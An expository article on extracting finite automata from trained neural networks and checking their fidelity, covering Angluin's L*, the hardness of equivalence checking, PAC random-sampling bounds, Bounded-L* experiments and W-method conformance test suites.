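# Checking automata extracted from neural networks: random sampling, test suites and fidelity scores

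## Extracting an automaton from a network, and why the result must be checked

Automaton extraction is a method for describing what a trained neural network does. It applies to networks that read a sequence of symbols and accept or reject it, such as a network that checks whether a string is a valid email address. Extraction produces a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states that should accept and reject the same sequences as the network. People can read a small automaton as a diagram. They can also model-check it, which means using a program to prove that no input makes it break a stated rule.

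The extraction of automata from neural networks goes back to the 1990s. An early method divided the space of a network's internal values into boxes and treated each box as a state. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav note in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2018) that its inventors demonstrated it on networks with 8 such values. Later networks have hundreds or thousands. A conclusion drawn from an extracted automaton holds for the network only to the extent that the two return the same verdicts. Extraction does not guarantee this agreement, so it has to be checked.

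### Words, languages and acceptors

An alphabet is a finite set of symbols, and a word is a finite sequence of them, including the empty word, which has no symbols. A language is any set of words. A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) defines a language using states and arrows between them. One state is the start state, some states are accepting, and every state has exactly one outgoing arrow for each symbol. The DFA classifies a word by beginning at the start state and following the arrow for each symbol in turn. It accepts the word if the last state is accepting.

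*Optimizing automata learning via monads* (van Heerdt, Sammartino and Silva, 2017) gives a small example of a DFA with three states and an alphabet whose only symbol is *a*. The start state is accepting and leads to a rejecting state, which leads to another accepting state that loops back to itself. The DFA therefore accepts every word except *a*, including the empty word.

A neural network can also classify words. A recurrent network keeps a list of numbers, its hidden state, and updates it after each symbol. When the word ends, a classifier uses the final hidden state to classify the word. A transformer takes in the whole word at once. It computes a list of numbers for each position, using a mechanism called attention to bring in information from other positions. The classification depends on the numbers at one position, usually the last.

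In a sense, a recurrent network on a real computer is already a finite automaton. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*, point out that if the hidden state holds D numbers of k bits each, an automaton with 2^(kD) states represents the network exactly. With a hundred 16-bit numbers, that automaton has 2^1600 states, or about 10^481, which is far too many to write down. Extraction aims to find a much smaller automaton that behaves the same way.

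### How L* builds an automaton

The best-known procedure for finding a small DFA is L*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987. It learns an unknown language through two kinds of query. A membership query asks whether a particular word belongs to the language. An equivalence query proposes a complete DFA, called the hypothesis, and asks whether it classifies every word correctly. If it does not, the answer must include a word that the hypothesis misclassifies, called a disagreement or counterexample. Weiss and colleagues were the first to run L* with a trained recurrent network answering the queries.

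In L*, two words can share a state if adding the same ending to both always leaves both in the language or both outside it. There are infinitely many endings, so L* tries only a few and records the results in an observation table. The rows are access words, which lead to the states found so far, and every extension of an access word by one symbol. The columns are endings. A cell holds 1 if the row's word followed by the column's ending is in the language and 0 otherwise, so filling a cell takes one membership query.

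L* can read a DFA off the table only when the table is closed and consistent. The table is closed if the row of every extended word matches the row of some access word, so that every arrow has a state to point to. It is consistent if, whenever two access words have the same row, appending the same symbol to both gives two words that also share a row. Otherwise, one arrow would have to point to two states.

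Suppose a network accepts exactly the words whose length is not 1, and nobody knows this yet. The run goes as follows.

1. The table starts with one access word, the empty word, and one column, the empty ending. The network accepts the empty word (1) and rejects its extension *a* (0). No access word has a row of 0, so the table is not closed, and L* makes *a* an access word.
2. The new extension is *aa*, which the network accepts. Its row matches that of the empty word, so the table is closed, and it is consistent as well. The hypothesis has two states, one accepting and one rejecting, and each *a* switches between them. It accepts the words of even length.
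3. L* submits this hypothesis in an equivalence query. The answer is no, with the disagreement *aaa*: the network accepts it and the hypothesis rejects it.
4. L* adds *aaa* and all its beginnings to the access words. The table is now inconsistent. The empty word and *aa* both have the row 1, but one more *a* turns the first into a rejected word and the second into an accepted one. L* therefore adds *a* as a second column, and the two rows come apart.

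| Word | followed by nothing | followed by *a* |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 1 | 0 |
| *a* | 0 | 1 |
| *aa* | 1 | 1 |
| *aaa* | 1 | 1 |
| *aaaa* | 1 | 1 |

The table has three different rows, hence three states, and the DFA that L* reads off is the correct one.

The two-state hypothesis in step 2 matched the network's verdicts on all the words tested up to then (the empty word, *a* and *aa*), but it was wrong about every odd length from 3 upwards. The table gave no sign of this error, which only the equivalence query revealed.

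The University of Oxford's lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*, which cover a later variant of L*, explain why a disagreement always leads to at least one new state. The learner can read the disagreement symbol by symbol, at each point replacing the part already read with the access word of the state that the hypothesis has reached. Before the first symbol is read, the word is unchanged, so the network gives its original verdict. After the last symbol, only an access word is left, and the network's verdict on it matches the hypothesis's wrong answer on the disagreement. The verdict must therefore flip at some symbol, which a binary search can find. With *aaa*, it flips at the second *a*, because the hypothesis treats *aa* like the empty word but the network gives different verdicts when *a* is added to each. The learner therefore adds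 a new state for *aa*.

If the table distinguishes two access words, they must lead to different states in any correct DFA. The hypothesis can therefore never have more states than the smallest correct DFA, and if that DFA has m states, L* needs at most m equivalence queries. It also needs few membership queries. For ten states, two symbols and counterexamples of up to 100 symbols, the bound in the notes is fewer than 400. These guarantees require that some DFA defines the language and that every equivalence query is answered correctly.

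### Why nobody can answer the equivalence query

Membership queries are easy to answer when the target is a network, because the network's output on a word is by definition the correct answer. Answering equivalence queries is almost always infeasible for practical systems, according to *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025). Weiss and colleagues called the problem "likely to be intractable" for recurrent networks and aimed for an automaton that is observably equivalent to the network, which is a weaker requirement than accepting exactly the same language.

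It is easy to check whether two DFAs are equivalent. A program follows both machines in parallel and checks every pair of states they can reach on the same input. For machines of 10 and 20 states, there are at most 200 pairs. The same method would work in principle for a recurrent network of fixed precision, but a network with 2^1600 states makes for far too many pairs to check.

Without a limit on precision, it can be impossible even in principle to decide whether a network and an automaton are equivalent. In *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020) proved that no algorithm can decide this for recurrent language models built from ReLU units (units that output their input if it is positive and zero if it is not). These models, and the automata they are compared with, give each word a numerical weight instead of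 accepting or rejecting it, so they are equivalent if they give every word the same weight.

Marzouk and de la Higuera's proof relies on the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program ever stops, which no algorithm can solve. An older construction encodes any program's memory in the hidden state of such a network, with one unit that stays at 0 while the program runs and changes to 1 when it halts. The two researchers chose the output weights so that, as long as this unit stays at 0, the network gives the word of n *a*'s the weight 1/2^(n+1). A one-state automaton always gives this word that weight. The network and the automaton are therefore equivalent if and only if the program never halts. No algorithm can compute a distance between network and automaton either, because knowing whether the distance is zero would tell us whether they are equivalent.

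This proof does not apply to practical networks, because it needs hidden values of unlimited precision. Comparing a practical network with an automaton can still be hard, however. Marzouk and de la Higuera also considered the largest gap between the weights that a network and a probabilistic automaton assign to any word up to a fixed length. Deciding whether this gap exceeds a given threshold is NP-hard, even for a network that stores each value in two bits, so no efficient general method exists unless P = NP.

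These theorems concern weights, but an extracted DFA only accepts or rejects words. The corresponding question is whether a DFA accepts the same words as a network that accepts every word whose weight reaches a set threshold. Marzouk and de la Higuera list this as open, but another of their results seems to come close to answering it. They show that no algorithm can decide whether such a network accepts any word, which is equivalent to deciding whether it agrees with the DFA that rejects every word.

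The results for transformers are more recent. Bergsträßer and colleagues analysed unique-hard-attention transformers, a simplified kind in which each position draws on exactly one other position, the one with the highest attention score. Deciding whether two of these accept the same language is EXPSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem solvable with an exponential amount of memory. Under standard assumptions, this takes doubly exponential time. Bergsträßer and colleagues proved the same for deciding whether one transformer accepts any word, which is again a comparison with the DFA that rejects everything.

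The difficulty arises because small transformers can enforce enormous counts. Bergsträßer and colleagues constructed a family of transformers, of size polynomial in n, whose shortest accepted words have at least 2^(2^n) symbols, which is more than four billion at n = 5. An automaton that rejects everything would agree with such a transformer on every word anyone could feed in, even though the transformer accepts some longer words.

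These theorems describe the worst case. They rule out an efficient procedure that could be trusted on every network. The question may well be easier for a particular trained network, because training is not designed to produce networks that simulate Turing machines or count to 2^(2^n).

A black-box tester, who can only run the network and see whether it accepts each word, may have to try every word up to length n to be sure that an extracted automaton agrees with the network on all of them, as Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues note in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026). The number of such words grows exponentially with n. Suppose the automaton rejects every word, and the network has rejected every word tried so far. If even one word remains untried, the network might accept it, and the automaton would then be wrong.

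Even when a small DFA describes a network's behaviour, finding that DFA can take exponentially many queries. Angluin (1988) observed in *Queries and Concept Learning* that a language containing just one binary word of length n has a DFA with n + 2 states, yet identifying it can take 2^n − 1 queries. For n = 40, the DFA has 42 states, and the accepted word is one of about 1.1 trillion candidates. The lower bound holds even with equivalence queries, provided that a "no" doesn't come with a word on which the proposed DFA and the language disagree. L* is fast because it receives such words, which a network cannot supply.

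### Fidelity and accuracy

The designers usually had an intended language in mind when they trained the network, so there are three possible comparisons, which are easy to confuse. Fidelity is how far the automaton agrees with the network, and the network's accuracy is how far it agrees with the intended language. The comparison between the automaton and the intended language is the easiest to misread, because it seems to measure the quality of the extraction but doesn't.

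Checking an extracted automaton against the intended language instead of the network can mislead, as the earlier example shows. Suppose the designers wanted a network that accepts the words of even length, but training gave them one that accepts every length except 1. The two-state hypothesis from step 2 matches the intended language, but it is wrong about how the network treats every odd length from 3 upwards. Anyone who relied on it would conclude that training had succeeded. The three-state DFA doesn't match the intended language because it describes the network exactly, including its errors.

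Suppose a network misclassifies 2% of a collection of words, and the automaton extracted from it disagrees with the network on 2% of the same collection. The automaton's own error rate against the intended language can then be anything from 0% to 4%, because there are only two possible verdicts, so the automaton is right whenever it disagrees with a mistaken network. An automaton with a perfect score on the task may therefore have missed the network's mistakes, which are what most people extract an automaton to find.

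Weiss and colleagues extracted automata from networks that had reached 100% accuracy on both their training and test data. In the process, they found words that the networks misclassified and that were in neither data set. If they had judged the automata by agreement with the intended language, they would have counted a correct finding about the network as an extraction error.

Conclusions about the network therefore depend on checking the automaton's fidelity to it. Because the equivalence query cannot be answered, researchers check fidelity in four other ways. The first is random sampling, in which they draw words from a fixed probability distribution. If the network and automaton agree on all of them, researchers obtain a statistical bound on how likely a disagreement is under that distribution. The second is a conformance test suite, a set of words computed from the automaton's states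 and transitions and designed to expose any system that differs from the automaton and has at most a given number of extra states. Third, researchers with access to the network's hidden states can group these into a finite abstraction, compare it with the automaton, and refine the grouping where it is too coarse. The fourth is a fidelity score, which measures agreement on a chosen set of words, most simply as the share on which the automaton and network give the same verdict.

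## Random sampling with an error bound

Random sampling is the simplest substitute for an equivalence query. If the hypothesis and the network disagree on any of the words drawn, L* uses that word as a counterexample. If they agree on all of them, the hypothesis passes. Angluin proposed this substitute in her 1987 paper on L*, basing it on Leslie Valiant's 1984 framework of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. Mayr and Yovine applied it to neural networks in *Regular Inference on Artificial Neural Networks* (2018).

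Random sampling requires less from the network than any other check. The tester needs only the network's yes-or-no outputs, not its weights, hidden states or training data. da Silva and Yovine (2026) adopted random sampling for this reason in *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*. They wanted to extract grammars for nested brackets from transformers, but the existing method searched through a recurrent network's hidden state. Replacing that search with sampling lets the method work on any system with yes-or-no outputs. Sampling also requires no assumption about how many states the network would need as an automaton, and it provides an explicit error bound.

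### How many words a check needs

Let D be the probability distribution from which the tester draws words, and let p be the disagreement rate, the probability that a word drawn from D is a disagreement. The tester chooses in advance ε, the highest disagreement rate to tolerate, and δ, the highest acceptable risk of passing a hypothesis whose disagreement rate is above ε.

Suppose p is greater than ε. The network and the automaton then agree on a random word with probability 1 − p, which is less than 1 − ε. The probability that they agree on all of m independent words is less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). The last bound equals δ when m = (1/ε) ln(1/δ). With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, the check needs 4,606 words.

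A run of L* makes one such check for every hypothesis, and each check is another chance for a bad hypothesis to slip through. With a 1% risk each time, ten checks could bring the total close to 10%. Angluin's solution was to spend the risk in shrinking portions: δ/2 on the first round, δ/4 on the second, and δ/2^i on round i. These portions never add up to more than δ, however long the run. Setting e^(−εm) equal to δ/2^i gives the sample size for round i, rounded up to a whole number:

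m_i = (1/ε)(i ln 2 − ln δ)

For ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, this is 5,299 words in round 1 and 11,537 in round 10, because each new round adds about 693 words. The formula does not include the size of the network, the alphabet or the number of states. Raising confidence by making δ ten times smaller adds about 2,300 words to each of these samples, but raising accuracy by making ε ten times smaller requires ten times as many words. If a random word reveals a disagreement with probability p, finding one takes 1/p draws on average, so Weiss and colleagues warn that random sampling may take a long time once the network and the automaton are similar.

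The derivation requires the words to be independent of one another and of the hypothesis. The tester therefore has to draw a fresh sample in every round, because L* built the new hypothesis to fit the disagreements found in earlier samples. The words that L* chooses for its membership queries can't be used as a sample either. In one of da Silva and Yovine's runs, on a transformer trained to recognise balanced brackets, the learner tried 12,001 inputs with mismatched brackets, and the transformer accepted 9,535 of them. This proves that the transformer accepts some malformed words, but 79% is not an estimate of how often it does so, because the learner had steered towards inputs of that kind. Da Silva and Yovine point out that such an estimate would require drawing malformed inputs from a fixed distribution, independently of the learner.

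Da Silva and Yovine chose ε and δ according to how long each query took. For artificial targets, which are quick to run, they set both to 0.005, so the first check takes 1,199 samples. For the transformer, they raised both to 0.05 because every query meant running the model. The first check then takes 74 samples.

### Bounded-L*: stopping a run that might never end

L* is certain to stop if some DFA defines the target language, but a network can accept a language that no DFA defines. For example, checking balanced brackets requires counting how many are open, and a DFA has finitely many states, so it can count only up to a limit. Every hypothesis for such a language is wrong about some words, and if each check finds one, L* adds states forever. Because a real network has finite precision, L* must stop eventually in principle, but not necessarily within a practical time.

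Mayr and Yovine's solution, Bounded-L*, is a capped version of L*. *Regular Inference over Recurrent Neural Networks* (Mayr, 2019) caps both the number of states and the length of the words in membership queries. *Property Checking with Interpretable Error Characterization for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Mayr, Yovine and Visca, 2021) presents the algorithm with only the cap on states. Each round runs as in L*, except that m_i random words replace the equivalence query. If a hypothesis that has reached the cap fails this check, the algorithm still returns it, together with the disagreement.

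An automaton returned at the cap has failed its last check, so the guarantee with ε does not apply to it. The failed check is still informative, however, because an automaton that disagrees with the network on 5 words out of 5,000 is clearly better than one that disagrees on 2,000. Mayr and colleagues prove a weaker bound for this case. If the last check finds k disagreements, then with confidence 1 − δ the disagreement rate is at most the largest value, over all rounds up to the cap, of

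(m_i ε + ln C(m_i, k)) / (m_i − k)

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k words out of m. With k = 0 the expression reduces to ε.

If ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01 again, and the check in round 1 finds five disagreements, the first term of the numerator is 5.3 and the second is 38.1. Dividing their sum by 5,294 gives a bound of about 0.0082, roughly eight times the rate the tester asked for. The same five disagreements in round 10 would give 0.0046 for that round, because the sample is larger, but the theorem takes the maximum over the rounds, so the bound would still be 0.0082.

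This bound is loose. Five disagreements in 5,299 words is an observed rate of 0.00094. The exact probability of k disagreements is C(m, k) p^k (1 − p)^(m−k), but the derivation leaves out the factor p^k, which is about 2 × 10^−13 for p = 0.003 and k = 5. A tester who keeps that factor can compute the standard exact binomial limit, which is the highest rate at which five or fewer disagreements would still have a probability of δ/2. Here that limit is 0.0027, a third of the published bound.

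The published proof also has a gap. Mayr and colleagues add up the risk over the rounds as if k were fixed, but k is known only when the run ends. A guarantee that holds for each fixed k may not hold when k depends on the sample, because the risks for different values of k could add up.

The theorem still holds, because the gap in the proof can be closed. If there are k or fewer disagreements among m words, then some set of m − k words all show agreement. There are C(m, k) ways to choose m − k words, and the words in any one choice all show agreement with probability (1 − p)^(m−k). The product of these two quantities, which the proof uses to bound the probability of exactly k disagreements, therefore also bounds the probability of k or fewer. For any true disagreement rate p, the formula gives too low a figure only if the number of disagreements is at or below a certain threshold. This is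 a single event with probability below δ/2^i, so the proof doesn't need to sum over k.

Mayr considered two other ways to use a failed check. One is to keep ε and calculate the remaining confidence. With five disagreements in round 1, his formula gives an upper bound on the risk of more than 10^14, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. The other is to decide in advance how many disagreements to tolerate and enlarge the sample accordingly. Tolerating one disagreement in round 1 takes about 14,900 words by his formula instead of 5,299, although about 7,400 are enough by the exact binomial calculation. Enlarging the sample restores the full guarantee, but L* may still never stop, so Mayr kept the cap.

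He also compared the bounds with disagreement rates measured on 20 random data sets, using ε = δ = 0.05. From one poorly trained network he extracted an automaton 20 times with a cap of 10 states. Every run hit the cap, and the runs produced six different automata with 11 to 13 states. Their measured rates were all below both the bound and 0.05. A second network, trained on other examples of the same language, gave eleven different automata with 4 to 27 states. Their measured rates were all above 0.05, but none exceeded the bound. The automaton that a tester gets from a capped run therefore depends heavily on chance.

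### What happened in extraction runs

Mayr and colleagues ran Bounded-L* on networks they had trained for four tasks. Two of the tasks were Dyck languages, which consist of balanced brackets. Dyck-1 has one kind of bracket, Dyck-2 has two, and both include a filler symbol. They trained each network on 500,000 words of up to 20 symbols. On 50,000 other words, the Dyck-1 network made no mistakes and the Dyck-2 network was 99.65% accurate. The other two networks classified sequences of actions as valid or invalid runs of a cruise controller or of an online shop. The certified error in the table is the error bound at the end of a Bounded-L* run, which equals ε if the last check passed.

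| Network | Requested ε | Words in last check (mean) | Certified error (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1 | 0.005 | 1,899 | 0.005 |
| Dyck-1 | 0.0005 | 20,093 | 0.0005 |
| Dyck-1 | 0.00005 | 203,007 | 0.00005 |
| Dyck-2 | 0.005 | 1,795 | 0.0056 |
| Dyck-2 | 0.0005 | 18,222 | 0.044 |
| Dyck-2 | 0.00005 | 186,372 | 0.162 |
| Cruise controller | 0.01 | 808 | 0.073 |
| Cruise controller | 0.001 | 8,071 | 0.227 |
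| Cruise controller | 0.0001 | no run finished | none |
| Online shop | 0.01 | 863 | 0.01 |
| Online shop | 0.001 | 8,487 | 0.001 |
| Online shop | 0.0001 | 83,482 | 0.0001 |

On Dyck-1 every run passed, even at ε = 0.00005, where the last check used about 203,000 words and a whole run took ten seconds on average. When Mayr and colleagues also made δ ten times smaller, the sample grew by 46,052 words, exactly as the formula predicts. No DFA defines Dyck-1, so if the network learned the language fully, each automaton that passed still misclassifies infinitely many words. Such words must have been very rare in the random samples, presumably because random words seldom contain deeply nested brackets.

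On Dyck-2, asking for an error a hundred times smaller led to a certified error almost thirty times larger. At ε = 0.005, a hypothesis only has to agree with the network on about 1,800 words. Since a passed run counts as exactly 0.005, a mean of 0.0056 implies that most of the five runs passed. At ε = 0.00005, the sample is a hundred times larger and exposes disagreements that the smaller one would usually miss. L* then keeps adding states until it reaches the cap without passing the check, and the certified error depends on the number of disagreements instead of on ε. The automaton itself may also be worse, because fixing one disagreement can create others, so the last hypothesis in a long run is not always the best.

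Much of the rest arises because the bound is loose. In a sample of 186,000 words, a certified error of 0.162 corresponds to disagreement on only about 2% to 4% of the words. At that sample size, the true disagreement rate is very likely within a few tenths of a percentage point of the observed one. Testing the final automaton once more on a fresh sample and computing the exact binomial limit could give a much tighter bound.

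The cruise controller followed the same pattern. At ε = 0.01, four of the five runs finished within the limit of 200 seconds, and all four exceeded the cap on states. At ε = 0.0001, none finished. The two networks whose runs all passed, Dyck-1 and the online shop, were also the only two that made no mistakes on their test data. Four networks are too few to establish a rule, but one is plausible because a network's scattered mistakes follow no simple pattern. A small automaton therefore cannot reproduce them, and a large enough sample will contain some.

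Results from the 2023 TAYSIR competition, in which teams extracted models from recurrent networks and transformers, show a similar split. *Analysis, Evaluation and Improvement of Active Regular Inference Algorithms* (Garat, da Silva and Iturbide, 2024) describes its authors' team entry, which used L* with ε = δ = 0.01. On six of the eleven tasks, the check passed within seconds. The six automata had 2 to 10 states and made almost no errors on the competition's test words. On four tasks the check never passed. The team let L* run for 15 to 21 hours and submitted automata with 16,000 to 38,400 states, which were wrong on 2% to 8% of the test words. On the remaining task, no automaton they extracted did better than one that rejects every word, which was wrong on a third of the test words.

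### Estimating the rate instead

The test described so far is pass or fail, and a single disagreement is enough to fail it. The alternative is to count the disagreements in a sample and estimate p from their share. Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far a sample average can stray from the true average, says that m words put the estimate within ε of p with confidence 1 − δ if

m = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

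Because ε is squared, small values require very large samples. For ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01 the formula gives about 2.65 million words, 500 times as many as the 5,299 of the zero-disagreement test in round 1. The resulting estimate, however, works at any level of disagreement. If a network and an automaton differ on around 10% of words, about 26,500 words are enough to estimate the rate to within one percentage point. For rates near zero the sample is larger than necessary, since Hoeffding's inequality allows for the much larger random variation of a rate near one half.

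Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models*, present their approach as based on Hoeffding's inequality, but they used it for only part of their experiments. They compared three ways to check whether a network satisfies a specification. The first is plain random testing, and its pseudocode uses the Hoeffding count. (The accompanying proof swaps the error and confidence parameters, but this makes no difference in the main experiments, where both are 0.0005.) The other two methods extract an automaton and use Angluin's count, which grows with 1/ε.

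At their settings, Hoeffding's formula requires 16.6 million words, while Angluin's requires 16,589 in the first round. Their recommended method, which checks the specification while it learns the automaton, used 28,318 membership queries on average, too few for even one Hoeffding check. Random testing didn't need the larger count either, because their procedure stops at the first counterexample. A network can pass only if the sample contains no counterexamples, and Angluin's smaller sample is sufficient for that case.

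### What a passed check asserts

Before a run starts, the procedure has at most a probability δ of returning an automaton that passes its check but disagrees with the network on more than a fraction ε of words drawn from D. This guarantee applies to the procedure as a whole and holds for any network and any D, provided that the tester draws the words independently.

The probability that a particular automaton that has passed is within ε may be lower than 1 − δ. Suppose that a laboratory makes 1,000 extractions with δ = 0.01, from networks so irregular that every hypothesis has a disagreement rate just above ε. Up to ten of the runs may pass without violating the guarantee, and every automaton that passes is bad. How far to trust a particular pass depends on how common good hypotheses are, which the formula does not take into account. Mayr notes that a sample which passes in round i gives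 a confidence of at least 1 − δ/2^i. That figure applies only to the test in that round, and the confidence for the whole run is still 1 − δ.

A pass also does not mean that the two languages are equal. With ε = 0.001, the network and the automaton may differ on about 1,000 of every million words drawn from D, and two automata extracted from the same network may differ from each other on twice as many. Every disagreement counts equally toward the bound, however important it is. Mayr extracted several automata with ε = δ = 0.05 from another network for an online shop. The network accepted a sequence in which the customer empties the shopping cart and then completes a purchase. Most of the automata rejected it, so someone reading those automata would not have learned of the network's mistake.

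Zuurmond (2024), in *Probably Approximately Correct Automata Extraction from Neural Networks*, shows that a check can pass an automaton that is slightly wrong. He trained a network to accept words that contain the digits 1 to 5 in order, with letters scattered between them. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the first extracted automaton passed even though it went back to the start state after a digit out of order instead of rejecting the word. It therefore accepted words in which the correct sequence came later. Only 24 of the 8,928 test words had this form, well within the permitted 1%.

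Zuurmond then repeated the extraction 200 times. In 119 runs the automaton matched the intended language exactly, and in just five it reproduced at least one of the words that the network got wrong. When he lowered δ to 0.01, the error did not appear in any run. This is a surprisingly large improvement for a change that adds only about 160 words to each check.

He also extracted automata from a network that he had trained on palindromes (words that read the same in both directions), a language that no DFA defines. L* stopped after 96 rounds, when the automaton passed a check on 6,954 random words. The automaton was generally right about short words but rejected most long ones, including long palindromes that it should have accepted. These errors hardly affected the check, because a long random word is almost never a palindrome. When he set ε to 0.0001, the run did not finish within five minutes.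 A tester who cares about long palindromes would have to draw words from a distribution in which they are common, and the bound would then apply to that distribution.

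## Test suites built from the extracted automaton

A test suite can use what L* has already learned about the network, which random sampling does not. When L* proposes a hypothesis, its observation table contains an access word for every state and a set of endings that tell the states apart. Testers can combine these into words that visit every state and follow every arrow of the hypothesis, including parts that random words almost never reach. For example, if a state can be reached only through a ten-letter password, a random word begins with that password about once in 141 trillion draws, while the state's access word reaches it in one query.

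Engineers developed this approach, called conformance testing, to check whether a device, such as a piece of network equipment, behaves as its specification requires. In extraction, the hypothesis serves as the specification and the neural network as the device.

### The W-method

The classic way to build a conformance test suite is the W-method, which Vasilevskii published in 1973 and Chow, independently, in 1978. Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues (2026), in *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata*, state it for DFAs. Each test word has three parts:

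- an access word from a set P, which has one access word for every state of the hypothesis, including the empty word for the start state
- a middle word, which can be any word of up to k + 1 symbols
- an ending from a set W, which includes the empty word and has, for any two states, at least one ending that leads one of them to acceptance and the other to rejection.

The suite P·Σ^(≤k+1)·W contains every word formed by joining a word from P, up to k+1 letters from the alphabet Σ, and a word from W. The tester runs the network on each word and compares its output with that of the hypothesis. The suite is k-complete, which means that it detects any system that behaves differently from the hypothesis and has at most k more states, where k is chosen by the tester.

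The earlier network that accepts words of every length except 1 shows why k matters. The wrong two-state hypothesis accepts the words of even length, so P contains the empty word and *a*, and the empty ending alone is enough to tell the two states apart. For k = 0 the suite consists of the empty word, *a* and *aa*, and the hypothesis passes because it classifies all three correctly. For k = 1 the suite also contains *aaa*, which the network accepts and the hypothesis rejects. The network needs three states, one more than the hypothesis has, so only the larger suite is guaranteed to detect the error.

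Kocsis and colleagues give an example with two symbols, a DFA that accepts a word if its second-to-last symbol is *a*. It has four states:

| Access word | Verdict | Verdict after one more *a* |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | reject | reject |
| *a* | reject | accept |
| *ab* | accept | reject |
| *aa* | accept | accept |

No two rows have the same pair of verdicts, so W needs only the empty word and *a*. For k = 0 there are three middle words (the empty word, *a* and *b*), which makes 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 combinations. These give only 14 different words: the empty word, *a*, *b*, *aa*, *ab*, *ba*, *aaa*, *aab*, *aba*, *abb*, *aaaa*, *aaba*, *abaa* and *abba*.

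Now suppose the network has a fifth state, which it enters when it reads *b* in the start state. From there, *a* leads to the state for *a*, as it should, but another *b* leads to the accepting state for *ab*. This network wrongly accepts *bb* but agrees with the hypothesis on all 14 words. The suite for k = 1 has 29 different words, including *bb*.

### Why passing the suite proves equivalence

*Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (Kruger, Junges and Rot, 2024) presents the proof of k-completeness in two steps. Suppose the hypothesis has n states that all behave differently, as they always do with L*. Suppose also that the network behaves like a DFA with at most n + k states and agrees with the hypothesis on the whole suite.

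The first step shows that an access word followed by at most k symbols can reach any state of the network. Take two access words that lead to different states of the hypothesis. W contains an ending that, when added to both, gives one word the hypothesis accepts and one it rejects. Both of these longer words are in the suite, so the network also accepts one and rejects the other, and the two access words therefore lead to different states of the network. This means the access words reach n different network states, which leaves at most k others.

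Any network state can be reached from the start by a route that visits no state twice. The start is one of the n states that access words reach, because P contains the empty word. After the last of these n states on the route, the route passes only through the k other states, each at most once, so it has at most k symbols left. The access word for that last state, followed by those symbols, reaches the given state.

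The second step matches every network state with a hypothesis state. Let u be an access word followed by at most k symbols. We match the state u reaches in the network with the state it reaches in the hypothesis. If another such word v leads the network to the same state as u, the network gives u and v the same verdict after any ending. The suite contains both words with every ending in W, so the hypothesis also gives them the same verdicts after those endings. Since W distinguishes all hypothesis states, u and v lead the hypothesis to the same state, and the matching doesn't depend on which word is chosen.

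The arrows match as well. When a symbol s is added to u, the network moves to a state that some word v of the same kind as u also reaches. The word us has at most k + 1 symbols after its access word, so the suite contains it with every ending in W, and the same argument shows that us and v lead to the same state of the hypothesis. This is why the middle words need k + 1 symbols instead of k. Since the two machines start in matching states, they stay in matching states whatever they read. The empty word is in W, so matching states give the same verdict, and the network and the hypothesis agree on every word.

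### How fast the suite grows

The price of this proof is the number of middle words. A hypothesis with 5 states, 2 symbols and 4 endings gives at most 5 × (2^(k+2) − 1) × 4 test words. With the 26 letters and two brackets that researchers often use for bracket languages, the alphabet has 28 symbols and the suite grows much faster:

| Extra states k | Test words, 2 symbols | Test words, 28 symbols |
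|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 580 |
| 3 | 620 | 12.7 million |
| 10 | 81,900 | 1.7 × 10^17 |
| 20 | 84 million | 5.1 × 10^31 |

At one millisecond per word, testing 84 million words takes about 23 hours. Even the 12 million words needed for three extra states take a lot of compute if each query runs a large model.

No construction can avoid exponential growth in the size of the suite. An automaton for one of Angluin's single-word languages, which accepts only one binary word of length m, needs just m + 2 states. If the hypothesis has one state and rejects everything, a suite that exposes every wrong system with up to m + 1 extra states must therefore include all 2^m words of length m. Random sampling avoids this growth because it tolerates a small rate of disagreement.

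Testers can reduce the number of endings. The W-method tries all of W after every middle word, although one or two endings are often enough to tell a particular state from the rest. The Wp-method uses all of W after middle words of up to k symbols. After middle words of k + 1 symbols, it tries only the endings needed to identify the state that the hypothesis reaches there. The HSI-method uses state-specific endings throughout. The sets of endings for any two states must share one that distinguishes them, because testers can compare two states only if they have tried the same ending on both. Both methods produce k-complete suites. But even if one ending per state were enough, the suite for 5 states and k = 20 would have about 21 million words.

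### Finding disagreements early

The order of the words in the suite matters a great deal during a run of L*, because L* can continue as soon as it has one disagreement. Kruger and colleagues report that random orders find disagreements sooner on average than various fixed ones. The order doesn't matter for proving equivalence, which requires running the whole suite.

The randomised W-method drops the length limit on the middle words. It joins a random access word, a random middle word and a random ending from W. In one common version the length of the middle word is also random, with short words frequent but long ones still possible. Another version starts the same number of words from every state.

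Starting test words with access words can make an error much easier to find. Suppose a hypothesis has 11 states in a row, two symbols and four endings, and the network goes wrong only after the 10-symbol access word of the last state, four particular symbols and a particular one-symbol ending. A random 15-symbol word exposes the error with probability 1 in 32,768, while a word from the randomised W-method with four-symbol middle words does so with probability 1 in 11 × 16 × 4 = 704. However, the randomised method loses k-completeness unless the tester records the words and continues until every word of the k-complete suite has come up.

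Kruger and colleagues also shrink the suite by leaving symbols out of the middle words. They offer three rules for choosing which symbols to keep:

- Keep the symbols that, somewhere in the hypothesis, lead to a different state other than a dead end.
- Keep those that still have such an effect within a few steps of the current state. In many protocols, for example, login commands do nothing after the login.
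- Keep groups of symbols that occur together in one part of the hypothesis.

In their example of a coffee machine with four inputs, two inputs never change the state of the hypothesis. Leaving these out of the middle words reduces the suite for k = 2 from 112 words to 12.

Each rule can discard the symbol that would expose an error, and testers cannot know in advance which rule suits a system. Kruger and colleagues therefore mix the full suite with the three reduced ones. At first, test words are equally likely to come from any of the four. Whenever a suite produces a disagreement, later test words are more likely to come from it, but a fifth of all choices remain purely random.

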